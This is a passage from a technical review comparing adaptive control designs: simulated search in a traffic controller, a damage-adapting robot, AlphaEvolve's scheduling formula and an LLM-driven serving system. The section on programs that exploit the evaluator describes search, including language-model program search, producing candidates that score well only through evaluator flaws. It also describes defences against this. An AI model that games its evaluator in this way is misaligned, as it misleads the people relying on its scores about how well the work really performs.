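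Restarting the search can also hurt performance. The monitor runs four tests, one for the average and one for the variance of both speeds and turns. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, 19% of checks would restart the search when nothing had changed. Real but irrelevant changes also cause restarts. When Ramsey and Grefenstette varied the target's size every 50 episodes, the frequent restarts left less time for learning and performance fell, even though the size had no effect on the task.

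Breitsameter (2018), in *Anytime Learning*, points out that the original system did better than a learner with no monitor, except just after a change, when it had to start over. Prothmann similarly objects that Anytime Learning has to relearn when old conditions return, whereas the organic scheme still has the rules.

This objection is weaker against the later version, which stores its best strategies for past conditions. After a change, half of the new starting population comes from up to five of the most similar past cases, a quarter from the previous population, and an eighth each from default strategies and nearly random ones. In a run of 30 periods that alternated between fast targets and sharply turning ones, this version did better than the original, almost always by a statistically significant margin. But the stored strategies still have to compete in the simulator before the robot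 can use one, while XCS-T can run a stored plan immediately.

These tests took place entirely in simulation, and the monitor could measure exactly the settings that changed. Changes in a real robot may be harder to track. Parker's *Punctuated Anytime Learning* moves the learner to a separate computer, which periodically sends its best solution to a simple robot. Without a direct link from the robot's sensors, the simulator is difficult to keep up to date with changes in the robot.

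### A robot with thousands of gaits in store

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) prepared a real six-legged robot for damage that their simulator did not include. The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers set how its joints move in each gait.

Before the robot goes into service, an algorithm called MAP-Elites fills a map with simulated gaits. The map sorts them by the share of time that each leg touches the ground. With five levels for each of six legs, it has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites first simulates some random gaits and puts each in its cell. It then repeats three steps:

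1. Pick a stored gait at random and mutate a copy.
2. Simulate the new gait to find its speed and its cell.
3. Store it if the cell is empty or contains a slower gait.

After 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map contained roughly 13,000 gaits. Unlike Prothmann's search layer, MAP-Elites keeps the best gait of each kind, even if other kinds are faster. A gait that hardly uses the left middle leg may be unremarkable on an intact robot but very useful if the robot loses that leg.

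When the robot senses that its performance has dropped, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures the result. It then corrects the predictions for that gait and for similar ones. After one trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the correction is

new prediction = simulated speed + k × (measured speed of the tested gait − its simulated speed).

The similarity k depends on the distance d between the two gaits in the map:

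k = (1 + a + a²/3) × e^(−a), where a = √5 × d/ρ.

The setting ρ controls how far a correction spreads. The value of k is 1 for the tested gait, 0.52 for a gait at distance ρ, and 0.03 for one at distance 3ρ.

Suppose the fastest gait in simulation reaches 0.30 metres per second, but the damaged robot manages only 0.06 with it, a shortfall of 0.24. For a gait at distance ρ from the tested one, the predicted speed drops from 0.29 to 0.16. For a very different gait, at distance 3ρ, it drops only from 0.26 to 0.25, so the robot would try that gait next. After more trials, the calculation combines all the measured errors. The robot also gives a bonus to gaits whose speeds are still uncertain. It stops testing when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest prediction in the map.

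Cully and colleagues ran 40 experiments in each of six conditions and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The speeds for the new gaits are medians.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
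| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

With damaged or missing legs, the robot needed a median of eight trials and 66 seconds to find a working gait, and between 3 and 16 trials in 90% of cases. It never diagnosed the damage, and the simulator continued to model an intact robot. The map was essential, because when Cully and colleagues applied the same kind of trial-and-error search directly to the 36 numbers, it found no working gait.

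XCS-T could borrow two ideas from this design. The first is to store different kinds of plan for the same traffic. In the truck example, the 45-second cycle had a simulated delay of 15.8 seconds but a real delay of 26.1 seconds. If XCS-T had also stored the 60-second cycle, which had a simulated delay of 16.7 seconds, it would soon have switched to that cycle and measured a real delay of 23.1 seconds.

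The second is to share corrections between similar plans. If XCS-T had 20 stored plans that all looked too good for the same reason, it might have to run each of them to find out. Running each plan once, for two 70-second cycles, would take 47 minutes in total. If corrections were shared with a similarity of 0.5, the 10.3-second error measured for the 45-second cycle would immediately raise the prediction for the 60-second cycle from 16.7 to 21.9 seconds. That is still low enough for XCS-T to try it, but XCS-T would rule out plans that had looked only slightly better than 26.1 seconds without trying them.

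However, live trials are less disruptive for the robot than for the intersection. A bad gait wastes about eight seconds, while eight trials at the intersection would take 19 minutes and bad plans would leave queues behind.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google's AlphaEvolve searches for programs. Language models propose changes to a program's code, an evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become starting points for further changes. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes how Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. The evaluator was a simulator built from snapshots of past workloads.

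AlphaEvolve looked for a formula to rank the machines that could take a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The resulting formula gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. One with 8 cores and 10 gigabytes free scores −4.6. If the second machine took the job, it would have six cores left but only 2 gigabytes of memory, so those cores might stand idle.

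Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across all its data centres. Later measurements confirmed the simulator's results. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the formula had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

This is good evidence that a rule found in a simulator can work in a large live system. But job placement is easier to simulate than traffic, because checking whether a job fits on a machine is mostly arithmetic. The harm the formula could do was also limited, since Borg ranks only machines it has already found suitable. The formula does not learn in service, so if workloads change enough to make it a poor choice, engineers have to notice and run another search.

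### Programs that exploit the evaluator

A search can find candidates that score well because of a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose a traffic simulator averages delay only over vehicles that cross the stop line. Permanent green for lane A and permanent red for lane B would then score almost perfectly, because the average would leave out every vehicle waiting in lane B. Prothmann's encoding excludes this plan by giving every phase a minimum green time. A search that can rewrite a whole control program has many more ways to exploit such a flaw.

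Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tried three open-source program-search systems on ten computing problems, mostly with simulators. They conclude that the resulting programs are only as good as the evaluators that score them. To prevent exploits, they recommend restricting which code the search may edit and testing candidate programs on varied cases.

Other flaws are harder to spot. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for valid workloads on which each of 30 evolved programs did worse than the human-written program it was meant to improve. They found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 cases of longer running times, 11 of higher memory use, 7 of crashes or invalid results and 6 of worse solutions.

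One of the human-written programs assigns language models to processors by scanning the list of processors once for each model. An evolved version scans the whole list again for every processor it considers. With 50 models and 100 processors, the number of steps rises from about 5,000 to 500,000. The evolved program scored better on the original test workloads, but in a live system, demand could change before it finished.

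When Zhou and colleagues penalised such weaknesses during the search, the final programs avoided them but improved less on the human-written ones. In some cases the best robust program was close to the original. Part of the earlier gain had evidently depended on what the evaluator left out.

The organic scheme has some protection against this problem because a tested rule's condition limits it to traffic similar to what the search layer simulated, at least until XCS-T widens the condition. An evolved scheduling program has no such condition, so it runs on every workload it receives.

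Another precaution is to check the simulator before trusting the design it recommends. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested whether language models can tell when a simulator's errors lead it to recommend the wrong design. They introduced errors into a simulator of language-model servers and built 29 pairs of problems. In both problems of a pair, the faulty simulator made wrong predictions and recommended the same design, but according to the original simulator, that design was the best in only one of them.

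A program that always followed the recommendation would score 50%. Among the 13 language models, GPT-6 Sol scored 66% and Grok 4.7 scored 67%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost as well as they had with the original simulator, where they were nearly perfect. The best models could therefore be useful reviewers, but they can only find errors that are detectable by comparing the simulator with a description of the system. If neither includes delivery vans blocking a lane, a reviewer is unlikely to notice the omission.

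### Keeping the model up to date

*Autopoiesis* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) manages servers that run language models. It uses something like a digital twin, which is a simulation kept up to date with data from the real system. The live part follows a policy, a program that decides how to divide requests among the machines and when to rearrange them. It regularly sends a record of recent requests and available machines to a second part, where a language model rewrites the policy's code. An evaluator calibrated to the real system tests each version under the recorded conditions. When the search finds a better policy, the system puts it into service.

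Preliminary tests showed why one fixed policy was not enough. A policy tuned for steady demand lost 40% of its throughput during bursts, and one tuned for bursts lost 35% when demand was steady. In the main experiments, the evolving system outperformed existing serving systems by 34% on average and by up to 53%.

The records keep the simulated demand current, much as the detectors do for Prothmann's search layer. They would not by themselves correct a wrong estimate of how long a machine takes to process a request. A digital twin can therefore match the current situation and still wrongly predict what an action will do.

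### Correcting predictions or repairing the model

The designs give these answers to the four questions:

| System | Searched for in the model | Sent to the live system | Learned live | Response when model and world disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prothmann's controller | Signal plans for the current traffic | The best plan from each search | The delay each plan causes | Correct the predictions of the rules used |
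| Anytime Learning | Complete strategies | One strategy, which replaces the old one | Settings for the simulator | Update the simulator and restart the search |
| Cully and colleagues' robot | The fastest gait of each kind | The whole map of gaits | The speeds of the gaits it tries | Correct the predictions for similar gaits too |
| AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg | A formula for ranking machines | One formula, tested on new workloads | Nothing | Leave it to engineers |
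| Jiang and colleagues' servers | Policy code | A policy that beats the current one | Recent demand and available machines | Search again with the new data |

The robot coped with a missing leg by correcting its predictions alone, because its map already contained gaits that barely used that leg. XCS-T stores many plans, but often only one or two for the same traffic conditions, so it has few alternatives when the simulator is wrong. The search layer could send it the best plans with short, medium and long cycles. This would need little extra computing because the search already simulates hundreds of plans, though it might have to keep some kinds of plan from being discarded early.

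Repairing the model is more useful when an error lasts and affects many rules. In the truck example, changing one simulator setting would improve every later search. But a wrong repair would also affect every later search, while a wrong correction to a prediction affects only one rule or a few similar ones.

None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same task. The evidence for correcting predictions is stronger, because it comes from a real robot whose simulator was badly wrong. The tests of Anytime Learning show that repairing the simulator works when the system can measure the settings that have changed, which is a much easier case.

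A controller could both correct individual predictions and repair the simulator, since live results also show when a repair is needed. If one plan causes several seconds more delay than predicted, correcting its prediction is enough. If ten plans with different green times all do, the simulator is probably at fault. If the errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all ten would err the same way only once in 512 cases. The controller could then recalibrate the simulator while the live system continued to run on its corrected rules.
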